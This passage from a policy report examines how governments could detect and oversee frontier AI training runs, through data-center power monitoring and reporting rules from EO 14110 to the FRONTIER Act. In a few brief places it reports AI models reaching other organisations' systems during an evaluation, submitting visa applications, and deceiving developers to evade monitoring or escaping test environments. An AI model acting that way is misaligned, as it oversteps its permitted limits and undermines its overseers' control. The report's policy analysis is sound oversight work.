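The closest thing to a test at a real site happened by accident in July 2025, when engineers at the utility Dominion Energy noticed swings of 10 to 15 megawatts, repeating every 2.5 seconds, on a transmission line in Virginia. They suspected that the grid had become unstable after another line went out of service. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a data center rated at 100 megawatts and found that they were part of its normal operation.

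They then examined about a year of readings, starting when the site first drew power in June 2024. During the first summer, the load cycled about every 1.4 seconds. The 2.5-second cycle appeared nearly a year later, and the most common cycle was five seconds long. Each pattern lasted at least several days before another replaced it.

This is encouraging for the method because it shows that a rhythm inside a real data center can pass through the site's power equipment and remain visible on the grid. But Mishra and colleagues don't say what the chips were doing, so the readings can't show whether a detector would have been right to report training. The five-second cycle is also slower than any that Kimpson and colleagues' detector looks for, although the detector might have picked up a faster overtone. Slow cycles may be common in large runs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI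 Training Clusters* (2026) cites power swings measured during training that repeat every one to tens of seconds. The detector can search for slower rhythms if it uses longer stretches of data.

A proper test would need fast power readings from a large site and a log of its jobs. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a November review of 160 documents on how data centers behave electrically, lists 19 sets of field observations, including Dominion's, but none of them is a test of whether training can be recognised.

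### The meter and who would install it

In the simulation, the detector needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over a full second combines the high and low parts of a one-second cycle, so the cycle doesn't show in its readings. Averaging over a full second cut detection to about a third, as did taking only one reading a second.

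Two readings a second is a bare minimum. A meter that samples too slowly can show a fast oscillation as a slower one. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2024 a grid monitor at a bitcoin mine in Texas showed an oscillation of about 7.5 cycles a second when the true figure was about 23. The same error could make a harmless electrical oscillation appear in the range the detector searches. A filter can remove fast oscillations before the meter samples the load, but then the meter needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

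Utilities already own instruments that are fast enough, though not the ones they use for billing.

| Instrument | Usual rate | Would it show a one-second rhythm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing meter | One reading every 15 minutes or so | No |
| Control-room telemetry (SCADA) | One reading every 1 to 5 seconds | Poorly at best |
| Phasor measurement unit (PMU) | 30 to 120 readings a second | Yes |
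| Waveform recorder | Thousands of readings a second | Yes, but most save data only during disturbances |

Transmission companies use monitors called PMUs to watch for instability. Chatterjee and colleagues consider them reliable for oscillations between 0.1 and 2 cycles a second, which covers both the detector's range and the five-second cycle in Virginia. The telemetry that FERC wants large loads to supply would probably be too slow at the usual control-room rate.

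The utility or transmission company would be the natural choice to install the monitor, at the substation that serves the site. Some already have a reason to. An alert from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, recommends that grid companies require high-speed monitors such as PMUs at sites with large loads, according to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*. The monitors are meant to protect the grid, so a government would still need legal access to the readings to use them for AI oversight.

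Efforts to protect the grid could also weaken the signal. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, limits swings that repeat 0.1 to 5 times a second to 10 megawatts at a data center's grid connection. Larkfield's 30-megawatt swings would probably exceed that limit, so its owner would have to smooth them. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) lists options for doing this, including batteries, capacitors and limits on how fast chips change their power draw. According to the paper, simple smoothing makes the swings smaller without changing their rhythm, so a detector could still find them if they were large enough. If batteries flattened the load completely, the meter would have to go inside the site, between the batteries and the chips. A campus with its own gas turbines would also need a meter inside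 the site, since one at the grid connection would miss the power the turbines supply.

### What a government could learn

The method is most useful at a site that is not supposed to be training. Suppose a court has ordered Orrin to stop its training run but allowed it to keep serving customers from Larkfield. Location checks couldn't show whether Orrin had obeyed, but if a strong rhythm in the site's power draw continued for hours, officials would have a reason to send an inspector that same day. If the rhythm disappeared, that would be some evidence that Orrin had complied, at least at Larkfield.

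Without such an order, the detector would probably report training at Larkfield on most days, so officials would learn little from it. They could still compare the dates when the rhythm of the power draw changed with the dates Orrin gave for its runs.

The method can't find unknown sites, because someone has to choose where to put the meter. The power swings fade quickly with distance. In Virginia, they spread out across several lines and transformers, and Mishra and colleagues found no significant effect on the nearest power plant. A utility with fast monitors at every substation might notice a training rhythm from a customer not listed as an AI site, but it would already know it had a customer that large.

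Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to detect than pretraining, because most of its chips may be running inference. The chips that update the parameters work in step, but they may be a small part of the site and may wait minutes for each new batch of attempts, a cycle much too slow for this detector. The simulation did not include reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how often the detector would miss it.

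It was also not designed for asynchronous runs, in which chips don't wait for one another at every step. When Kimpson and colleagues tested their three more elaborate classifiers on a simulated asynchronous run, one detected it every time, but the other two did so 47 and 59 percent of the time.

A run split between campuses is easier to detect if the chips within each campus still work in step, even if the campuses merge their copies of the model only every few hundred steps. Each campus's power draw would then have its own rhythm, but the readings would not link the two campuses. If the campuses shared gradients at every step, their rhythms would have to match and drift together, and fast meters at both sites could provide good evidence that they were working on the same run.

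## The reporting rules under Executive Order 14110

Orrin's engineers could quickly tell an official what they are training, where, and when they expect to finish, without anyone having to measure Larkfield's power use. From October 2023 to January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to make American developers report this kind of information.

### Section 4.2

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the department 90 days to start requiring reports. A company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model", or had demonstrated an intent to, would have to report on:

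- its training activities, underway or planned, and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

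These duties came close to covering all five facts that a government needs, beyond knowing that a building exists, to know that a frontier run is underway there. But section 4.2 didn't explicitly require a developer to name the cluster that a run would use, so the government might not be able to match a report about a run to a report about a cluster.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by what it could do, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. Nobody can test what a model can do before training it, so the order also set interim computing thresholds: 10²⁶ operations to train a model, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

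A president can't make private companies file reports without authority from Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry towards military needs. Its best-known powers allow the government to put its own orders ahead of other customers' and to finance factories. Section 705, which is less well known, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as needed to administer the act. The section also covers inspections of premises, sworn testimony and studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

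### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report, especially on their safety tests.

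BIS has not published the answers or said how many companies it surveyed. The closest figure available is its estimate, in the rule it proposed that September, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though BIS may have kept it vague to protect confidential answers. BIS also wrote that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. If so, the survey could have found few, if any, finished runs above 10²⁶ operations, and it would have been useful mainly for revealing plans and clusters.

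The survey was limited as a way to find training runs because it reached only companies BIS already knew about and covered only a single moment.

### The proposed rule

To fix both problems, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule, which it released on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024). The text in the Federal Register (2024) would require companies to report every quarter without being asked.

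The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. A cluster run by an American company's Malaysian branch would therefore have counted. A separate subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia would arguably have been outside the rule, as would a Chinese developer training in China.

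BIS kept the order's main thresholds but changed several details.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts towards 10²⁶ operations | All the training of a model | A training run |
| Models of biological sequences | Lower threshold of 10²³ | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, without sparsity |
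| Links between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Must the cluster be in one data center? | Yes | No |

Two of the technical details kept companies from manipulating their operation counts. BIS excluded speed gains from sparsity, a shortcut in which chips skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed it allows. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so a company couldn't halve its total by treating the pair as one.

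The rule defined training to include both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but it didn't say whether to add together the operations used in separate stages. Suppose Orrin uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Together, these put the model over the order's threshold, but Orrin's lawyers could argue that neither run is over the rule's.

Dropping the requirement for a single data center could have extended the rule to linked campuses like Microsoft's in Atlanta and Wisconsin. But the machines still had to be connected by "data center networking", and a lawyer might argue that a thousand kilometres of fibre doesn't qualify. The rule also applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, but left unclear whether renting the chips counts as coming into possession of them.

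It didn't specify a number format either. The 100,000 H100s that xAI had switched on in Memphis a week before BIS released the proposal were therefore just below the threshold at 16-bit precision and far above it at 8-bit.

### Notices, questions and answers

In the first of two reporting stages, a company would have had to email BIS if it was carrying out a run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. These notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October.

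BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 days to answer them. It had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. If BIS needed clarification, the company had seven days to provide it but could ask for more time. The rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

The questions had to cover the three subjects the order listed for developers, plus other information about safety, reliability and national security risks. The location of clusters wasn't a required subject, even though the order required companies to report it and BIS repeated that requirement in its introduction to the rule. BIS could still have asked about it, since the required subjects were a minimum.

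A company that had filed one notice had to keep writing to BIS for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. This is useful for detecting runs because a developer hiding a second large run would have to make a false statement to the government, which is riskier than staying silent.

### A run that starts the day after a notice

Suppose the rule is in force and Orrin starts a run of 10²⁶ operations, or slightly more, at Larkfield on 16 April, the day after a notice is due. The run uses the whole campus and finishes on 2 May. What the government learns in time depends on when Orrin decided to do the run. The table assumes that BIS sends its questions a week after each notice and that Orrin takes the full 30 days to answer.

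| When Orrin decides | First notice that must include the run | Detailed answers arrive | State of the run by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 15 January | 15 January | 21 February | Starts in 54 days |
| In February | 15 April | 22 May | Ended 20 days ago |
| On 16 April | 15 July | 21 August | Ended 111 days ago |

The rule works well in the first case, because the government learns of the run three months before it starts and has answers to its questions almost two months before. The outside channels give no comparable warning, since a run that is only planned uses no power or cooling. Most frontier runs probably resemble this case, because a company has to reserve tens of thousands of chips and prepare the data beforehand.

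In the second case, the government knows little more on the day before the run than that Orrin is planning one. The notice had to identify the planned activity, but not the start date, the site or the number of chips, so on 16 April an official would know that Orrin was going to train something large before 15 October. By contrast, the Commerce Department's proposed rule on foreign cloud customers, published that January, would have required expected start and end dates.

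The third case could arise without dishonesty if Orrin let a promising experiment grow past 10²⁶ operations or extended a run it had planned to keep just below the threshold. Either way, it would not have to report anything to the government until 15 July.

The government could also be wrong about a run that a company had reported, because the company didn't have to report a change of plan before its next quarterly notice. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. If the rule had been in force and the run had been large enough, Anthropic's 15 October notice would have listed a run for November. The company could have waited until 15 January to correct it, leaving officials to believe for two months that a run was probably underway when it hadn't begun.

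BIS also could not have learned from the notices where a run was taking place. If Orrin had reported Larkfield and three other clusters, BIS would have known four possible sites for the run. It would have had to ask which one Orrin was using, and Orrin could have moved the run after answering.

These problems come mostly from the reporting schedule, and BIS invited suggestions for more timely reporting. BIS could have required a short message within a day of the start, end or relocation of any run above the threshold. Developers already track these events closely, so reporting them would take very little extra work.

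The threshold is harder to fix, since the duty to report training runs wouldn't have applied to most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The duty to report clusters would have stayed useful longer, because developers have kept building larger clusters even as individual runs have become more efficient.

### Penalties

Under section 705 of the DPA, someone who willfully refuses to provide information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. At $2 per H100-hour, Larkfield's computing is worth $360,000 an hour, so Orrin would earn back the maximum fine in 100 seconds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill, H.R. 7688, would raise the fine to $100,000, which Orrin would earn back in about 17 minutes.

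The threat of prison is a much stronger deterrent, because it applies to the executives who make the decision. Lying in a report is a separate federal crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Large companies with many lawyers rarely risk prosecution to avoid emailing a report, and they also depend on the government for permits, export licences and contracts. But prosecutors have to prove willfulness, so a company that had read an ambiguous threshold in its own favour would have a decent defence.

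### Objections to the rule

Critics argued that Biden was using a law about production to regulate safety. Congress wrote the DPA so that the government could get enough steel, ammunition or vaccines, and section 705 supports that purpose. In their view, demanding test results from a company that makes chatbots goes far beyond it. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) mainly criticizes subsidies, but he makes a related complaint about the act as a whole, that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

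BIS answered that AI models were becoming part of military equipment, signals intelligence and cyber defence. The government therefore needed to know, it argued, how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for the armed forces and whether an enemy could sabotage them. This is a good justification for counting developers and clusters, which is similar to the surveys BIS does of other industries. It is weaker for tests of whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, though BIS argued that the defence industry has to prepare for such misuse too. No court ruled on the question before Biden's order was revoked.

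Collecting the answers would also have created a security risk by putting every leading developer's plans and security measures in one government office, an obvious target for spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The DPA prohibits officials from disclosing confidential answers, on penalty of a fine, unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. This deters leaks by officials but doesn't protect the answers from hackers. A rule that required only dates, sites and sizes would have created a much less valuable target.

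The burden on companies was small. BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Most of that time would presumably go into answering questions about security and testing, since the notices were short.

### Revocation

BIS accepted comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024 and hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so that day through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order.

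The proposed rule never took effect. BIS couldn't just finalize it now, because the text relies on the revoked order for its definitions and part of its authority. But the DPA didn't change, and neither did Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which lets the Commerce Department use the president's power to collect information. A president who wanted the reports back could have BIS propose a similar rule under them without a new law, as long as the DPA remains in force.

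### Could a government simply ask?

A government overseeing domestic developers may not need to treat them as suspects, which is the approach in much of the research on detecting training runs. The United States has a handful of frontier developers, whose addresses are known and whose executives live within reach of its courts. An official who wants to know whether Orrin is training a flagship model can write to Orrin and ask. The answer could include details that satellites and meters can't reveal, such as the model's name, its planned size and the date the run should end.

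The case for requiring companies to report is strongest when the government can check part of what they say. If Orrin reports 72,000 chips at Larkfield and a run that started on 16 April, BIS could compare the report with the supplier's sales records, the utility's readings and the cloud provider's bills. Checking a specific claim about a known building is much easier than searching the country for an unknown run. Orrin also can't be sure which records officials already have, so lying is riskier.

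A voluntary request may be enough for some purposes. The current administration relies on one in its June 2026 executive order, which encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before public release. Defense One (2026) reports that an earlier outline asked for 90 days, and that the final order forbids agencies to require licences or advance approval. Developers can decline the request, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to. Even when they agree, officials get access only when the model is nearly ready for release, by which time most of its training is probably over.

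The government would still need the DPA to make a request compulsory, and the act has repeatedly come close to expiring. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) doesn't list section 705 among the few sections exempt from the act's expiry date. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, so if BIS's rule had been in force, the notices due on 15 October would have come due when the government had no power to require them. Congress then extended the act to 30 January 2026, and later to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December as part of a stopgap spending bill, which became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

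On 5 December 2026, the power still exists but expires in six days. Congress has until then to agree on a full budget or another stopgap (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026), and either could extend the power again. Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950, so a long lapse seems unlikely. H.R. 7688 would extend the act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart as of August.

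The administration has no general objection to using the Defense Production Act. In October it turned to the act to increase production of petrol and diesel, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. On 16 November, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for the military, also under the act, according to Newsroom America. Surveying ten AI developers would take far less work.

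### How fast the answers could come

BIS took 88 days to go from Biden's order to its 2024 survey, but it was starting from nothing. It now has an old questionnaire, a list of companies, and standing clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much paperwork agencies can demand from the public. BIS's regulations require it to define the purpose of a survey first and to check that no other agency already has adequate data. For a survey of five or six questions to ten companies, these steps could take a few days.

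The proposed rule would have given companies 30 days to answer, but the DPA doesn't require BIS to wait that long. If BIS sent its letters three days after deciding to ask and gave companies a week to reply, it would have answers on the tenth day. If a 16-day run at Larkfield started on the day of the decision, BIS would learn of it while it was still underway. A 16-day run already in its second week would end before the replies arrived, so BIS would have to phone.

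A company could object that the questions have nothing to do with the defence industry. BIS would then have to go to court to enforce a subpoena, which could take weeks or months, and the run might be over before a judge ruled. The objection would also be stronger than it was in 2024 if the government's real aim was to enforce a stop order, because section 705 exists to help administer the DPA and a stop order would come from some other law. If Congress gave the government power to stop runs, it would be wise to add a power to ask about them. Still, if nine developers answered within a week and a tenth resisted, officials would know which one to investigate first.

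The answers to one round of letters could be out of date within days. The Defense Production Act also allows the government to demand regular reports and to make companies keep records, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could ask each developer for an ongoing log of its large runs instead of sending new letters every two weeks.

The more serious limit is that BIS can only write to companies it has heard of. In 2024 it estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology companies. As the computing needed for a given capability falls, smaller companies will be able to train models that only those 15 could have built before, and BIS won't have heard of some of them. A standing rule would require such a company to identify itself, but this would work only if the company knew about the rule and chose to obey it. To find companies that didn't come forward,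 BIS would have to use chip sales records, cloud bills and electricity filings to learn who has enough chips to be worth asking.

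## Reporting duties in force and proposed since 2025

Biden's reporting rule would have required developers to tell officials about planned training runs, though not necessarily their locations. Newer laws and proposals call for more documents from developers, mostly about safety procedures, accidents and ownership. Officials who want to inspect or stop a run need to know whether any of these documents would show that a run is underway, and where.

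| Law or arrangement | What officials receive | Shows a run in progress? | Shows where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration, incident reports within 72 hours | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations | Often | No |
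| China's filing rules | Security assessment and algorithm filing for public services | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Early warnings of breaches and similar problems | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version (a bill) | Registration, risk summaries, incident reports, verifiers' reports | Only if a verifier looks | Only if a verifier looks |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

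Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models inside the company, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the same office within 15 days of discovering it.

The quarterly summary comes closest to revealing a training run, because engineers may use a model internally while they are still training it. But Orrin could file a complete and honest summary of the risks from internal use without mentioning what it was training at Larkfield.

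New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state began registering developers in November. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Registration gives the state a list of each developer's owners, offices and contacts. The list would help officials reach all the large developers quickly, but it doesn't cover their data centers.

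Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks: companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. That purpose gives little reason to require the dates and addresses of training runs, since a safety test means the same thing wherever the developer trained the model.

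*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California that the training was underway or had stopped, and it won't require OpenAI to say when the training resumes.

### Why an incident report is not a run report

A developer files an incident report when something goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill whose definition of an incident resembles California's, covers cases where someone steals or tampers with a model's parameters, a catastrophic risk causes harm, the developer loses control of the model, or the model deceives the developer to get around its monitoring. A training run that goes smoothly involves none of these, so Orrin could train its flagship model from start to finish without having to file an incident report.

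The bill would require an incident report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report may concern a model whose training is already over. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed in September a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. An official could learn from this disclosure that Anthropic had a capable model to test, but not whether it was training another one.

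An incident during training could reveal a run, for example if a model broke out of its test environment during reinforcement learning. How soon a government would find out depends on the reporting deadline. For an incident on the first day of a 16-day run at Larkfield, California might not hear until the last day, while New York would hear with about 12 days left.

### The EU's two-week notice

Of the rules now in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report individual training runs. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ operations in training, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they plan large runs and set aside the chips beforehand. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they should therefore estimate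 the total before pretraining starts.

Suppose Orrin intends to sell its flagship in Europe and decides on 1 March to start a run of 10²⁶ operations at Larkfield on 16 April. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, a month before the run begins. If the run instead grows out of an experiment that Orrin expected to stay small, the notice is due on 1 May, two weeks after the run passes 10²⁵ operations on 17 April and one day before it ends.

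The notice must show that the model meets the condition. The Act doesn't require it to name a site or give start and end dates, and the developer doesn't have to send another notice when the run stops. An official in Brussels would therefore know that Orrin had a large model planned, in training or finished, but would have to ask which. The Commission can demand information from developers and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

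The Act also applies only to models that reach the European market. A developer that kept a model for its own research, or sold it only to Americans, might never have to notify anyone. Even for a model meant for Europe, a developer that wanted to delay could dispute the duty to give early notice, because another article exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission's reading is probably the better one, since a duty to report that a model *will* pass the threshold would have little purpose if it began only at release.

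American officials don't automatically receive these notices. An American developer planning a training run at an American site may therefore have to notify the EU but not the US government.

### China's filings and computing platform

China's main filing duty, set out in its 2023 rules on generative AI, applies to companies that offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. They must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a developer can finish a training run before it has to file anything.

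The Chinese government also collects information about computing centers. The industry ministry supports a national platform that matches customers with spare computing capacity, and by August 2025 ten provincial-level platforms had connected to it. Officials can use such a platform to see how much capacity a center has and how much is free. This information is more current than a construction permit, but it doesn't show whether a busy center is training a model or serving one. It is also unclear how much the platform covers the private clusters of companies such as Alibaba, where a frontier run is more likely. Officials can presumably learn more by asking the companies directly.

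### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied mainly on cooperation. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, signed agreements on national security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, 2026). In June, the administration followed with the executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026), which asks developers for early access to their models. Testers need a model that already works, so neither arrangement is likely to reveal a run in its first weeks.

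On 29 September, President Trump and several AI executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. Lau and colleagues list the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia as signatories. But The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not signed, and that Microsoft and Amazon had not joined either.

Companies that joined the accord promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. An auditor with access to a company's systems could see what it was training, but the companies did not promise to tell the government when a run starts. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it sets no penalty for breaking these promises.

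### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the vice chairs as Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI.

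According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

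The reporting is best understood as legally voluntary but backed by strong political pressure, although it sounds like a legal duty and some coverage treats it as one. A presidential task force can't impose duties on private companies without authority from Congress, and its leaders have cited no such authority for the reporting system. The White House also said that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stan.

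That pressure can be considerable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a model's release. Ferguson's own agency, the FTC, can compel answers. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents, as part of a consumer protection investigation. Such a subpoena could produce evidence about a training run, but only if the run was relevant to the investigation.

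The system is meant for reporting incidents, whatever its legal status. While Michael is still designing it, he could add a short form for reporting when a large training run starts, pauses, moves or ends. Companies already willing to report a break-in might agree to file the form, but the government couldn't rely on these reports without a law requiring them.

### What developers would file under the FRONTIER Act

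Several bills in Congress would make reporting compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has the most fully worked-out text. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and led it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

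| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Any that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on released models, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, disclosure statement, quarterly risk summary |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

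The disclosure statement in section 4(k) looks at first like a way to find training runs. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current one on file, so it would have to file before training. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists what the statement must contain:

- the developer's name and any other names it does business under;
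- the addresses of its headquarters and its other American offices;
- its main owners, including recent ones if it is privately held;
- three people to contact.

The list doesn't include data centers, clusters, models or runs. Orrin would have to mention Larkfield only if Orrin had an office there. Orrin would renew the statement once a year, or sooner if a frontier model changed hands, or if a frontier model or any of the listed information changed materially. Starting a new run would not require an update.

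There is a reasonable case for registering companies rather than models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, argues that officials should focus on the developer because a system's abilities come from its underlying models, the software around them and computing power. A register of developers also stays accurate for longer than a register of runs, but it only identifies whom officials can ask about those runs.

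### Stopping a run under section 8

Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if that activity posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power depends on better information than section 4(k) provides.

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without notifying the developer first. It would last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings, last 90 days and be renewable. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. At $2 per H100-hour, Larkfield's computing is worth about $8.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would exceed the value of the computing Orrin gained by disobeying.

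The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them continue. The government could therefore serve it on a cloud provider as well as on Orrin. The order would also cover models that Orrin made by modifying the suspended one, which would prevent Orrin from resuming from a checkpoint under a new name.

But the order has to identify a developer and a model. The Secretary would need to know that the model was in training, and section 4 doesn't require the developer to report that. Section 8 also doesn't explicitly require a suspended developer to list the sites it was using or prove that it has stopped. The Secretary could perhaps write such conditions into an order, since the bill allows restrictions that depend on specified safeguards.

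Another problem is that the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrin's lawyers could argue that a model halfway through its first run isn't yet a frontier model, so the Secretary has nothing to suspend. A model whose training at Larkfield ended just above the threshold would qualify only on the last day of the run. The government could reply that the bill also covers developers who have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which makes little sense if no model counts until it passes the threshold. California avoided most of this dispute by including the computing a developer intends to use.

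The July bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the 10²⁶-operation threshold but not lower it, even though Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

### What verifiers could find out

Supporters can answer that the government wouldn't need reports on training runs from the largest developers, because outside verifiers would already be looking at their records. Under section 5, a very large developer must give its verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes this as visibility into the developer's full operations. The Commerce Department could ask for the verifier's report and supporting material, and could order an extra assessment at any time.

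This would help if the department already had a question, such as whether Orrin had obeyed the Secretary's suspension of its flagship. A verifier familiar with the company's systems could check the job logs at every site, including sites unknown to officials, and would be much harder to mislead than a power meter.

It would be less useful as a warning. Verifiers would assess whether a developer's safety practices were adequate, and would have access only to what they reasonably need for that assessment. They would have to report at least once every six months, but Larkfield could complete eleven runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but an ordinary run would not qualify as such a risk.

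The Under Secretary could narrow the gap by regulation, without another law. The bill lets the department add to the contents of verifiers' reports, so the Under Secretary could require them to list large runs with their dates and sites. Officials would then have a good record of past runs at the biggest companies, and could require extra reports when they needed newer information.

Coverage would still be limited. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. A developer in the middle tier would have only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. Verification would also take time to start, because the department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

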